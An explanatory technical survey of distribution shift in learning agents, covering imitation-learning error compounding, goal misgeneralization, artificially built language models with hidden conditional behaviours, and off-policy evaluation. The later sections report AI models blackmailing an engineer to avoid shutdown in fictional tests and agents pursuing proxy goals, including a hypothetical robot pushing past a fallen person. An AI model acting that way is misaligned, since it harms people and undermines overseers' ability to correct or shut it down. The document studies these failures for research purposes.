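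An agent's errors can change which states it visits later, even when the world stays the same. The best-studied case is imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy an expert, such as a person steering a robot by remote control. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the agent to predict the expert's action in each recorded state, and the recordings contain only states the expert reached. Once the agent is in control, it makes mistakes the expert did not make, reaches states that are not in the recordings, and is more likely to make further mistakes there.

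*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has T steps, the loss at each step is at most 1, and the agent errs with probability ε on the states that the expert visits. Its total loss then exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. One factor of T arises because the agent can leave the expert's path at any of T steps, and the other because it may go wrong at every step after that. The bound is tight: some problems do produce quadratic growth.

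For example, an agent might err once in 1,000 steps on the expert's path and get every step wrong after its first error. On average, it would get about 4.9 steps wrong in a 100-step task and 18.8 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of errors. If it could return to the path immediately after every error, it would average only 0.1 and 0.2 wrong steps.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell observed the problem in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track floating in space. A simple controller learned from a person's demonstrations to steer using the image on the screen. More demonstrations did not reduce the number of falls off the track, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The agent that learned from it often got stuck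 right up against obstacles, where it had never seen the expert.

### Corrections on the agent's own states

Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects the expert's advice in the states that the agent reaches. The agent first learns from ordinary demonstrations. It then performs the task itself, and the expert gives the right action for each state along the way. The developers add these answers to all the earlier data, retrain the agent and repeat. On the floating track, with about one lap of new data per round, the agent almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. In the Mario game, the agent learned to free itself because the later data contained many examples of being stuck.

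DAgger's gain was smaller where errors affected later states less. In a test on handwritten words, the program could use its guess at one letter when reading the next. Reading each letter separately gave 82% accuracy, training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6%, and DAgger gave 85.5%.

Ross and colleagues also proved a guarantee that is a simplified form of the decomposition. If an agent errs at rate ε on the states it visits, and no single error adds more than u to the total cost when the expert takes over afterward, the agent's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most uTε. For a wrong corridor, u is small because a good driver soon gets back on course, so the bound grows only in proportion to the task's length, T. For a drop that ends the delivery round, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again T²ε. Corrections on the agent's own states therefore remove the quadratic growth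 only where the expert could recover from the mistake. Where recovery is impossible, the error rate has to be very low.

DAgger's guarantee also assumes that some policy of the chosen type can imitate the expert well on all the collected states, and it requires many rounds of training. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that corrections help only if they are accurate and cover the failures that matter. Labeling every state takes a lot of expert work, and letting a partly trained agent control the robot can be dangerous, so many later methods have a person take over when the robot is in trouble.

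*Learning to Fold* (2026), a report on a prizewinning robot that folds clothes, describes one such system. The organisers' demonstrations showed only clean, successful folds. The developer let the robot fold by itself, took over by remote control as soon as it began to fail, and handed control back after the correction. Training gave the corrections the highest weight and reduced the weight of the robot's own actions to zero over the five seconds before each takeover, so that it would not learn the behaviour that had led to the failure. *RePO-VLA* (2026), which uses a related method, reports that a robot's success rate at folding towels rose from 30% to 60% with twice as much recovery data and to 70% with four times as much.

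Developers can also obtain such data without giving the agent control. *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026) describes DART, a method that disturbs the expert's actions during demonstrations so that the recordings include recoveries. These recordings cover deviations near the expert's path, and those may differ from the deviations the agent would produce.

### What later work changed

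Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that behaviour cloning can often avoid quadratic growth, which researchers had long considered a basic weakness of the method. The T²ε bound remains correct, but it is based on the average error per step. They instead used the probability that the agent departs from the expert's choice at least once in an episode. The agent and the expert visit the same states until the first departure, so this probability is the same whichever of them is in control. The expected loss is at most this probability times R, the largest total reward possible in an episode.

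They then proved that training with the logarithmic loss, a common method, keeps the chance low. This loss penalises an agent by −ln of the probability it gave to the expert's action, and is also the standard loss for training language models on text. With n recorded episodes, the loss in return is at most proportional to R/n and does not otherwise depend on T. If every step can earn up to 1 point, R equals T and the loss in return grows linearly with T. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, they scaled the rewards so that R stayed the same, and the agent's loss in return did not grow with the length of the task.

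The proof requires an expert that always acts the same way in the same state, a type of policy that can represent the expert exactly, and one set of parameters for all steps. Under these conditions, DAgger and similar methods cannot improve on the result in general. If the expert's action in a given state can vary, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of T. Foster and colleagues caution that corrections may still help in practice, for instance when the network cannot represent the expert.

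Their argument does not hold for a steering angle or a motor force, because an agent never reproduces such a number exactly and so departs from the expert at the first step. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that settle by themselves after a disturbance. The proof covers agents whose actions vary smoothly with the state and contain at most some fixed random noise. In a simulation of one such system, sending no commands eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

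Simchowitz and colleagues found that agents could reduce the problem by carrying out several actions in a row before looking again, or using policies that randomise in more complex ways. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states also help. But if the system is unstable, no method that learns only from recordings of the expert can rule out exponential growth in errors. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) concludes that changing the learning procedure is not enough, and studies changes to how the agent acts and how people collect the data. These are worst-case results. The walking robot in Foster and colleagues' tests also had continuous actions, but its errors did not grow with the length of the task.

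### Language models and their own mistakes

A language model trained on existing text faces the same problem, called exposure bias, when it continues its own text. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) proves that the gap can grow quadratically in the worst case for a small "student" model trained on the writing of a larger "teacher". In on-policy distillation, the counterpart of DAgger, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its own next-token probabilities at each point the student reaches. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) uses this method to restore the reasoning of heavily compressed models.

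Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, arrived at a similar product of three factors in their bound on exposure bias. Apart from a smaller correction term, each possible token contributes the product of how often the teacher reaches that point in the text, how far the student's probability for the token differs from the teacher's, and how much extra error follows if the teacher is made to write that token. The extra error is large at "bridges", such as a plus or minus sign in a calculation, and small in "gardens", such as the choice between "great" and "excellent". The bound differs from the loss contribution in two ways, because it counts the teacher's visits and measures disagreement with the teacher instead of lost reward.

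Students trained on a mixture of the teacher's full probabilities and single tokens sampled from the teacher matched the teacher less closely on its own text than students trained on the full probabilities alone, but they performed better when generating their own text. Refined versions of the mixture also beat on-policy distillation and took about a tenth of the resources to train. How closely a student matched the teacher on the training states was therefore a poor predictor of how well it would do in use.

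An error can also directly make later errors more likely, because it becomes part of the text the model reads. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a table of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. To separate the effect of earlier errors from the effect of conversation length, they edited the record of the models' previous answers to contain a chosen share of mistakes. At turn 100, accuracy was lower than at the start even when the record had no mistakes, and it fell further as the share of mistakes rose. Larger models were no less affected by earlier mistakes, but models that reasoned before answering were not affected. Current agents usually reason first, so they may largely avoid this effect in tasks this simple.

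### Values that nobody has before deployment

The decomposition is exact, but an engineer does not know in advance the three quantities needed to fill in the right-hand side of the robot's table. The number of visits is unknown because, as Ross and colleagues point out, the only way to sample the states an agent will visit is to run it. Calculating the error rate requires knowing the right action in states that perhaps nobody has examined, and calculating the cost requires Q* for the new environment.

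Some of these gaps are easier to fill than others. A delivery schedule may show that the robot will often be at the dock, and correcting only the visits in the training figures would give a total of 528 and put the dock first. The schedule would not show the ice on the ramp or the effect of the new signs. Engineers can also try to estimate an agent's performance from old data, but that data may lack the states where the agent will fail.

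The lemma holds for any two policies, so a human operator's policy can replace the unknown optimal one. The loss from an action is then the return given up by taking it and letting the operator continue from there, and it is negative wherever the agent does better than the operator would have. This makes the calculation possible, though still difficult, because people can test what an operator would achieve from a given state, provided they know which states to test.

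## Situations too rare in training to shape the agent

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and was the only source of reward. They then put the coin in random places. The agents still ran skilfully to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin. In training, going to the coin and going to the right had required the same moves.

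Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. After a shift, the agent keeps its skills but behaves as if it had a different goal from the one its rewards were meant to teach. In an ordinary capability failure, the agent dies or gets stuck. Goal misgeneralization also differs from a badly chosen reward, because the reward in CoinRun was correct. It may be more dangerous than incompetence, since a capable agent can use its skills to reach very bad states.

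An average score can hide the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later version of the experiment, in which an agent trained the same way still collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. Many coins lie on the way to the end of the level, so an agent can pick them up by accident. A baseline agent collected the coin in 55.50% of levels, and the first agent's small advantage may only reflect better avoidance of monsters and lava.

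The agents' own value estimates gave no warning either. The training method, PPO, uses a second network called the critic to estimate the value of each state. Langosco and colleagues found that these estimates were about the same whether or not a coin was in view, and that they were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. A search for critical states based on this critic would probably have missed the coin. (Whether explanations of an agent's behaviour can reveal a proxy goal is a separate question.)

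### Why training leaves the goal open

PPO and many related methods improve a policy by following the gradient of its expected return J, which is the direction in which small changes to the network's parameters raise J fastest. Without discounting, the gradient is

∇J = Σ visits(s) Σ Q^π(s, a) ∇π(a | s),

where the first sum runs over states and the second over actions. A state's number of visits multiplies everything the agent could learn there. If the agent almost never reaches a state, the state barely affects the gradient, even if a mistake there would be very costly.

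Perfect behaviour at the dock edge, for example, would have saved the delivery robot only 5 points in 1,000 training rounds. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) points out that a small gradient can therefore mean either that the policy is close to optimal or that it rarely visits the states where it could do better.

In the extreme case, a situation never occurs in training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers two goals that have the same optimal policies in every training situation but different ones elsewhere. It proves that if we know only that a training process produces a capable agent that does well in training, the agent could pursue either goal.

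Something other than reward then determines which goal the agent learns, and that can be chance. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, agents learned to find a yellow line in a maze, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They usually chose the gem, which suggested that they preferred colour to shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) repeated this in a smaller maze with 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which determined their initial parameters and training levels. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the green line, while others still preferred the yellow gem.

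This is probably because computer images store yellow as a mixture of red and green. Some agents had apparently learned to detect the line in the red channel and others in the green channel, and both methods worked equally well in training. Among 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

The outcome is partly predictable. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of various shapes and colours, most of them in two stages with a different target in each. They then offered the agents pairs of objects and gave each object a single score per agent. For about 90% of the pairs set aside for testing, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Preferences from the first stage often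 survived the second. In a larger set of 298 agents, a simple model could also partly predict the preferences from the training history alone.

In these mazes, however, shape mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues had seen. A developer may be able to learn the tendencies of one set-up, but has little reason to expect them to hold in another.

### Two theorems about rare situations

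In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that agents went for the coin far more reliably if just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough to get agents to pursue the coin. But in a maze where agents had to find cheese near one corner, they kept relying on its location until it could appear across quite a large area.

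Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when situations are too rare to rule out a proxy goal. They consider an environment with many levels, an intended goal and a proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return under the intended goal. For example, a maze with the cheese in the corner does not distinguish "go to the cheese" from "go to the corner", but most mazes with the cheese elsewhere do.

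In training, a share α of the levels is C-distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing. In deployment, the C-distinguishing share rises to β. The worrying case is when α is near 0 and β is near 1.

The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which aims for the highest average return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. Training never finds the exact optimum, so they let the agent's average return fall short of it by up to ε, the optimisation slack. They prove that if α ≤ ε, some policy is within ε of the optimum in training, pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment, and falls more than βC short of the best return in deployment.

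The proof uses a policy that always pursues the proxy, even at the expense of the intended goal where the two conflict. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels. With α = 0.001, ε = 0.01, β = 0.9 and C = 0.8, the policy loses on average at most 0.001 in training but more than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 in deployment.

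The theorem shows only that such a policy would count as good enough. Whether training produces it depends on the network, the training method and chance.

The second theorem concerns a different training objective, minimax regret. An agent's regret in a level is the best possible return there minus the agent's own. During training, an adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent tries to minimize it. If the agent's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its return in deployment is within ε of the best possible, whatever α and β are.

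The deployment levels are among those the adversary could have picked, so regret in deployment cannot exceed the worst case. If the agent can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. The agent's regret in deployment is therefore at most ε. In the numerical example, that would be a loss of 0.01 instead of 0.72.

The stronger guarantee depends on a much stricter requirement, that the agent be within ε of optimal in every level, not just on average. The guarantee also weakens if the agent cannot tell levels apart. If two levels look identical but require different actions, every policy has some regret in at least one of them. Once the agent's regret on the deployment levels is below that unavoidable amount, training may stop improving it there.

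Training on the levels with the lowest return, instead of those with the highest regret, does not work, because the adversary can choose mazes in which walls surround the cheese. Every policy scores zero in these mazes, so the agent learns nothing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, and in most of their training set-ups about 80% of the levels the adversary kept were unsolvable. Unsolvable levels have zero regret, so an adversary that selects for high regret would not favor them.

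### Experiments in three mazes

To test the theory, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three maze games and varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 for comparison. They then tested the agents on distinguishing levels. The table's last column gives the approximate share of such levels that ordinary training needed to avoid goal misgeneralization.

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
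|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | The cheese can be anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | The cheese and the dish are apart | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Also collect keys for their own sake | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on non-distinguishing levels and competently pursued the proxy on the others, so they had learned to play the games. Two of the games required a share well above the 2% that was enough in CoinRun, which suggests that no single percentage is safe for every task.

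The researchers compared ordinary training with two approximations of minimax regret. Prioritised level replay keeps a collection of levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and trains on them repeatedly. ACCEL does the same but also makes small changes to those levels to create similar ones. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based version still worked when only 1% of training levels were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer. ACCEL was robust in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels when the researchers gave it each level's true maximum return, which they could calculate for these small mazes.

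In realistic environments, nobody knows the maximum return possible in a level, so practical methods use substitutes, as *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the highest return the agent had achieved in the level. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. High returns are hard to achieve by chance when a level has few chests, and the adversary did not favour the distinguishing levels as it had in the other games. If an agent has never done well in a level, its poor results can look like the best possible. Researchers are still working on better estimates, for example in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026).

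In Cheese on a Dish, when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, ordinary training eventually overcame the problem after the researchers continued it beyond the usual 200 million steps. This fits the first theorem, because longer training should reduce the slack ε. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

The other test changed how the game showed the dish to the agent. In the main experiments, six layers of the agent's input marked the position of the dish and only one marked the cheese, which made the dish easier to learn. With one layer for each, even ordinary training was fairly robust when distinguishing levels were a small share of training. The rarity of those levels had allowed the agent to learn the proxy, but the extra layers made this much more likely.

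### What minimax regret training assumes

Developers do not need to know the proxy goal in advance, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that developers can generate the rare situations and train on them. One version of ACCEL prevented misgeneralization even with no distinguishing levels in the original training set, because the researchers had allowed it to place the cheese anywhere when it edited a level. If a simulator for the delivery robot can only produce docks with gentle slopes, an adversary cannot generate one with a sheer edge.

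They also assume that the reward is correct in those situations, which the designers may never have considered. Suppose the robot's reward counts only parcels delivered on time, and the simulator produces a corridor blocked by a person who has fallen. Stopping to wait would increase the robot's regret, and the adversary would keep generating this situation until the robot learned to push past the person.

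### Language models with hidden alternatives

Both assumptions are harder to meet for language models because no simulator can produce every conversation a model might have. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built models designed to get worse at one kind of task when trained on another.

They first trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate two characters answering multiple-choice questions. "Alice" answered correctly when the prompt was labeled "Distribution: A" and refused when the label was B. "Bob" did the opposite. The questions were identical under both labels. After this training, the model responded as each character about half the time.

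The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding each correct answer. The model learned to respond as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on questions labelled A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65, while its accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 0.40 to zero. The model still had the ability to answer them, since only the label differed. Training on B had the reverse effect. The researchers saw the same pattern in other models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and when they replaced the labels with two different sets of questions.

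A simplified calculation shows why this happens. Suppose the model is a mixture of fixed policies, where policy i has weight wᵢ = exp(ηᵢ) / Σ exp(ηⱼ) and earns an average reward rᵢ in training. If r̄ is the average reward of the whole mixture, gradient ascent changes ηᵢ at the rate

wᵢ (rᵢ − r̄).

Over time, every policy that earns less than the highest reward disappears. If two policies tie for the highest reward, the one with the larger initial weight grows faster. When one of them pursues the intended goal and the other a proxy, training increases the lead of whichever started with more weight.

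In a larger version with six labels, each of 20 characters answered questions under three labels and refused them under the other three. Training on labels A, D and F raised accuracy under those labels to about 60% and reduced it to zero under B, C and E.

Another version tested whether repeated retraining on recent tasks would help. Each prompt included a year, and each character had a cutoff of 2024, 2025 or 2026, after which it refused to answer questions. Training on 2025 and then on 2026 improved accuracy for each year in turn, but accuracy for 2027 stayed at zero. This is not very surprising, because none of the characters answered questions from 2027, so training had no suitable policy to select.

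Barzdukas and colleagues describe their models as artificial and present them as proof that such failures are possible. The experiments do not show how often models acquire such alternatives by themselves. They do show that reinforcement learning can make behaviour in an untrained situation worse, whereas the gradient formula alone might suggest that the behaviour would merely fail to improve.

### Training data that changed behaviour elsewhere

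In tests, AI models from several companies had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's model Claude had done so. Most of the data meant to teach Claude 4 good conduct consisted of ordinary chats without tools, whereas in the dilemmas the model acted on its own with access to email and other tools. The researchers concluded that this difference between training and the tests was largely responsible, and that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned from existing text, including science fiction about misbehaving AI.

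Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a similar dilemma and did not give in to the temptation. The model's average rate of misconduct across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1%.

Training on 3 million tokens of quite different examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked the AI for advice, achieved the same improvement as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. The quality of the advice was crucial. In the final step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the rate of misconduct was 19%.

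In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, neither of which resembled the test. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

These results may have arisen because the test-like examples did not distinguish between two lessons. An AI that turns down a particular kind of temptation may have learned to act ethically, or only to recognise that kind of temptation. The reasons given in an answer and advice on many different problems both help to separate the two. This is an interpretation, and Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why some of their methods work.

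Results on a broader set of automated audits support it, however. Training directly on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misconduct on these audits, while the model trained on giving advice had the best overall score. Anthropic had also trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on test-like dilemmas. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training included the newer methods. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the data, but it does show that a model can pass a test its developers trained it for and still behave badly in situations they did not think to include.

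## Estimating a policy's performance from data another policy produced

Running a new policy is the surest way to learn how well it performs, but a bad policy may do harm before anyone notices. Engineers often have records of an older policy doing the same job, and off-policy evaluation uses these records to estimate the new policy's expected return. The older policy, which chose the recorded actions, is called the behaviour policy, μ, and the new one is called the target policy, π. The data consist of trajectories, each of which is a complete record of the states, actions and rewards in one episode.

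### The assumption of an unchanged world

The problem is solvable because both policies act in the same environment, a condition that Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, build into their definition of it. Under the target policy, a trajectory has probability

p(s₀) π(a₀ | s₀) P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) π(a₁ | s₁) P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) …

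Under the behaviour policy, the formula for the probability is the same except that μ replaces π. Dividing the first probability by the second cancels the starting-state and transition probabilities, and leaves only the product of π(a | s)/μ(a | s) over the steps. Engineers can calculate this product without knowing how the environment works.

If the world has changed, the terms no longer cancel. With new starting probabilities p′ and new transition probabilities P′, the product needs the extra factor

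p′(s₀)/p(s₀) × Π P′(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)/P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t).

The standard estimators leave this factor out, so they estimate how the new policy would have done in the training environment. In the earlier example of the delivery robot, the total loss rose from 33 points in training to 780 in deployment, although the policy didn't change. Because the policy was the same, every ratio would be 1, and off-policy evaluation on the training records would still give a loss of 33.

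Some shifts are easy to include. If the operator changes the rewards, engineers can rescore the recorded trajectories. If they compress the network, they can use the compressed network's action probabilities as π. They may be able to get p′ from a new delivery schedule. A wet ramp is harder to include because it changes the transitions, so someone would have to measure how the robot brakes on it. In *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and Li (2015) considered a correction with a similar ratio of transition probabilities for another purpose, and called it impractical because the true probabilities are unknown.

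Off-policy evaluation also requires that the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action that the target policy might take in the same state. The records must include everything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, simulated a programme of home visits in which families in greater need received more visits. A regression that ignored need estimated that visits had a negative effect, and the resulting rule was never to visit anyone. This rule achieved 81% of the best possible value, while always visiting would have achieved 94%. Rawat's data included each family's need, so better methods could correct the error. The standard estimators could not have corrected it without that information.

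### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution using samples from another. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) traces its use in this field to work by Precup and others in 2000.

Suppose the robot earns 10 points by turning left at a junction and 6 by turning right. The behaviour policy picks each direction half the time and earns 8 points on average. The target policy turns left 90% of the time, so it would earn 9.6. To get this figure from the old records, an engineer gives each left turn a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each right turn a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2:

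0.5 × 1.8 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 6 = 9.6

For longer tasks, let ρ_t = π(a_t | s_t)/μ(a_t | s_t) be the ratio at step t, and let w_t = ρ₀ρ₁…ρ_t be the product of the ratios so far. With n trajectories of H steps each, trajectory importance sampling multiplies each return G by the full product and takes the average:

V̂ = (1/n) Σ w_{H−1} G

This estimate is unbiased, which means that it would be right on average over many repetitions of the data collection. But it includes unnecessary noise, because it weights the first reward by the ratios of all later actions, which cannot have affected it. Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward only by the actions up to that point:

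V̂ = (1/n) Σ Σ_t γ^t w_t r_t

The outer sum runs over trajectories and the inner one over steps. This estimate is also unbiased, because each later ratio it leaves out has an expected value of Σ μ(a | s) × π(a | s)/μ(a | s) = Σ π(a | s) = 1. Leaving these ratios out usually reduces the variance.

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories:

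V̂ = Σ w_{H−1} G / Σ w_{H−1}

This estimate always lies between the lowest and highest recorded returns, which limits its variance, but it is biased. With only one trajectory, the weight cancels and the estimate is that trajectory's return. On average, that return equals the value of the behaviour policy. The bias disappears as the amount of data grows. Engineers can also apply the same division separately at each step, and Jiang and Li report that researchers consider this version the most practical of the family.

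Rawat's survey compares the three methods on a small log of engine-replacement decisions. The behaviour policy kept or replaced the engine with equal probability, while the target policy always keeps a low-mileage engine and replaces a high-mileage one. Each ratio is therefore 2 if the recorded action matches the target policy's choice and 0 if it does not. Only one of the 12 trajectories matched at all four steps, which gave it a weight of 16. The true value was 2.05. The trajectory estimate depended on that one trajectory alone and was 16 × 2.224/12 = 2.97. The weighted estimate was the same trajectory's return, 2.22. The per-decision estimate, which also used trajectories that matched only in the early steps, was 1.84.

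### Why a few long trajectories decide the estimate

The weights become much more uneven as tasks get longer. Suppose the robot makes 20 independent choices like the one at the junction. The average squared weight of one choice is

0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64.

If the choices are independent, these averages multiply, so after 20 steps the average squared weight is 1.64²⁰, or about 20,000. The average weight is still 1, so the variance of the weight is also about 20,000.

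Suppose every trajectory has a return of 1, so the true value is 1 under every policy. Trajectory importance sampling with 1,000 trajectories then has a standard error of √(20,000/1,000), or about 4.5. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about two million trajectories. The table shows where the variance comes from.

| Left turns out of 20 | Weight | How often under the behaviour policy | How often under the target policy |
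|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00004 | 18% | 0.0006% |
| 18 | 1,574 | 1 in 5,500 | 29% |
| 19 | 14,165 | 1 in 52,000 | 27% |
| 20 | 127,482 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 12% |

The target policy makes at least 18 left turns in 68% of its trajectories, but the behaviour policy does so in only about one in 5,000 trajectories. A set of 1,000 recorded trajectories has an 82% chance of containing no such trajectory, in which case the estimate averages only 0.32. A single trajectory with 19 left turns would add 14 to the estimate. The method is unbiased only because rare, large overestimates balance the usual underestimates.

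This can happen even when the policies differ only slightly. A language model's reply may contain 1,000 tokens, each of which is an action. If the average squared weight is only 1.01 per token, it reaches about 21,000 for the whole reply.

The recorded data may not reveal the problem either. Rawat calculated the exact variance of the weights in a simulated environment and found that the variance grew by a factor of about 1.43 per step, from 2.8 after four steps to 5.8 billion after 64. But the variance estimated from 100,000 simulated episodes was lower at 64 steps than at 32, because the trajectories responsible for most of the true variance were too rare to appear. A margin of error computed from such data may therefore be much too small.

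For short tasks, the usual margins of error can be reliable. With 1,000 trajectories of eight steps, Rawat's nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in 94% to 95% of repetitions for the three methods tested. Bounds such as Hoeffding's inequality, which Jiang and Li describe, hold for any distribution, but they depend on the largest value a weighted return can take. In the 20-step example, that value is 127,482, and the 95% bound from 1,000 trajectories is about ±5,500 for a quantity whose true value is 1.

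### Capped weights and estimated probabilities

A common remedy is to cap the weights or shrink the largest ones, which reduces variance but introduces bias. Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, propose a smooth version in which very large weighted rewards have little effect on the estimate. They tested it on simulated values with a true mean of 1 and occasional extreme values. With 1,000 values, the mean squared error was 1.02 for the ordinary average and 0.06 for the new estimator. However, the new estimator's bias was about 0.16 and did not shrink as the number of values rose from 10 to 10,000.

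This trade is risky when the large weights belong to dangerous actions. Suppose the behaviour policy drives off the dock on one visit in 1,000, and the target policy does so on half of its visits. Each recorded accident should have a weight of 500. If engineers cap weights at 10, they will estimate an accident rate of 1% instead of 50%. The cap has the greatest effect on actions that the target policy takes much more often than the behaviour policy, and an overseer most needs to know about those actions.

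The weights also depend on the behaviour policy's probabilities, which are often missing from the records, so engineers have to estimate them. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2019) found in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* that probabilities estimated from the same data often gave more accurate results than the true ones. If the robot's true probability of turning left was 0.5 but it happened to turn left in 55% of the records, dividing by 0.55 instead of 0.5 corrects for the extra left turns. The estimates introduce some bias, which disappears with more data if the engineers have chosen a suitable type of model for the behaviour policy.

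That condition is harder to meet in complex tasks. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) reports more accurate results with true probabilities than an earlier benchmark got with estimated ones. The two benchmarks also used different policies, so the probabilities may not explain the whole difference. Voloshin and colleagues found that poor estimates of the behaviour policy made methods that use weights less accurate than simple methods without them.

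### The direct method and fitted Q evaluation

The direct method avoids weights. Engineers can use the data to learn a model of the environment and then simulate the target policy in it, or they can learn the target policy's action values, Q^π, without a model. Fitted Q evaluation, which Voloshin and colleagues attribute to a 2019 paper by Le and others, takes the second approach. It starts with Q̂₀ = 0 everywhere and repeatedly trains a new function to predict, for each recorded state and action,

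r + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) Q̂_k(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. The first function predicts only the immediate reward, the second predicts the next two rewards, and so on. When the predictions settle, the engineers average the final Q̂ over the recorded starting states and the actions that the target policy would take there.

The function takes the action as an input, so the recorded action in s does not have to be one the target policy would usually take. The target policy is used only to average over a′. The method does not multiply ratios together, so the variance does not explode with the length of the task.

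The drawback is bias, because a function that is too simple to represent Q^π will be wrong however much data there is. Each round of training also builds on the errors of the previous one. Jiang and Li point out that this bias is generally hard to measure from the data, which they think makes the estimates less credible. If a state or action is rare in the data, the function has to extrapolate from others.

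Rare, extreme rewards also make estimation difficult, because estimators are usually trained to minimise squared error, which gives a few very large rewards a strong influence. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) tested this with rewards drawn from a distribution with infinite variance. In 400 repetitions, a method that learns the quantiles of the return produced only estimates between −0.2 and 0.2, while a notable share of the usual method's estimates fell outside that range.

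### Doubly robust estimation

The doubly robust estimator combines a learned value function with importance weights. For a task with one decision, it is the average of

V̂(s) + ρ (r − Q̂(s, a)),

where V̂(s) = Σ π(a | s) Q̂(s, a). The first term is the direct method's prediction. The second uses the recorded rewards to correct it.

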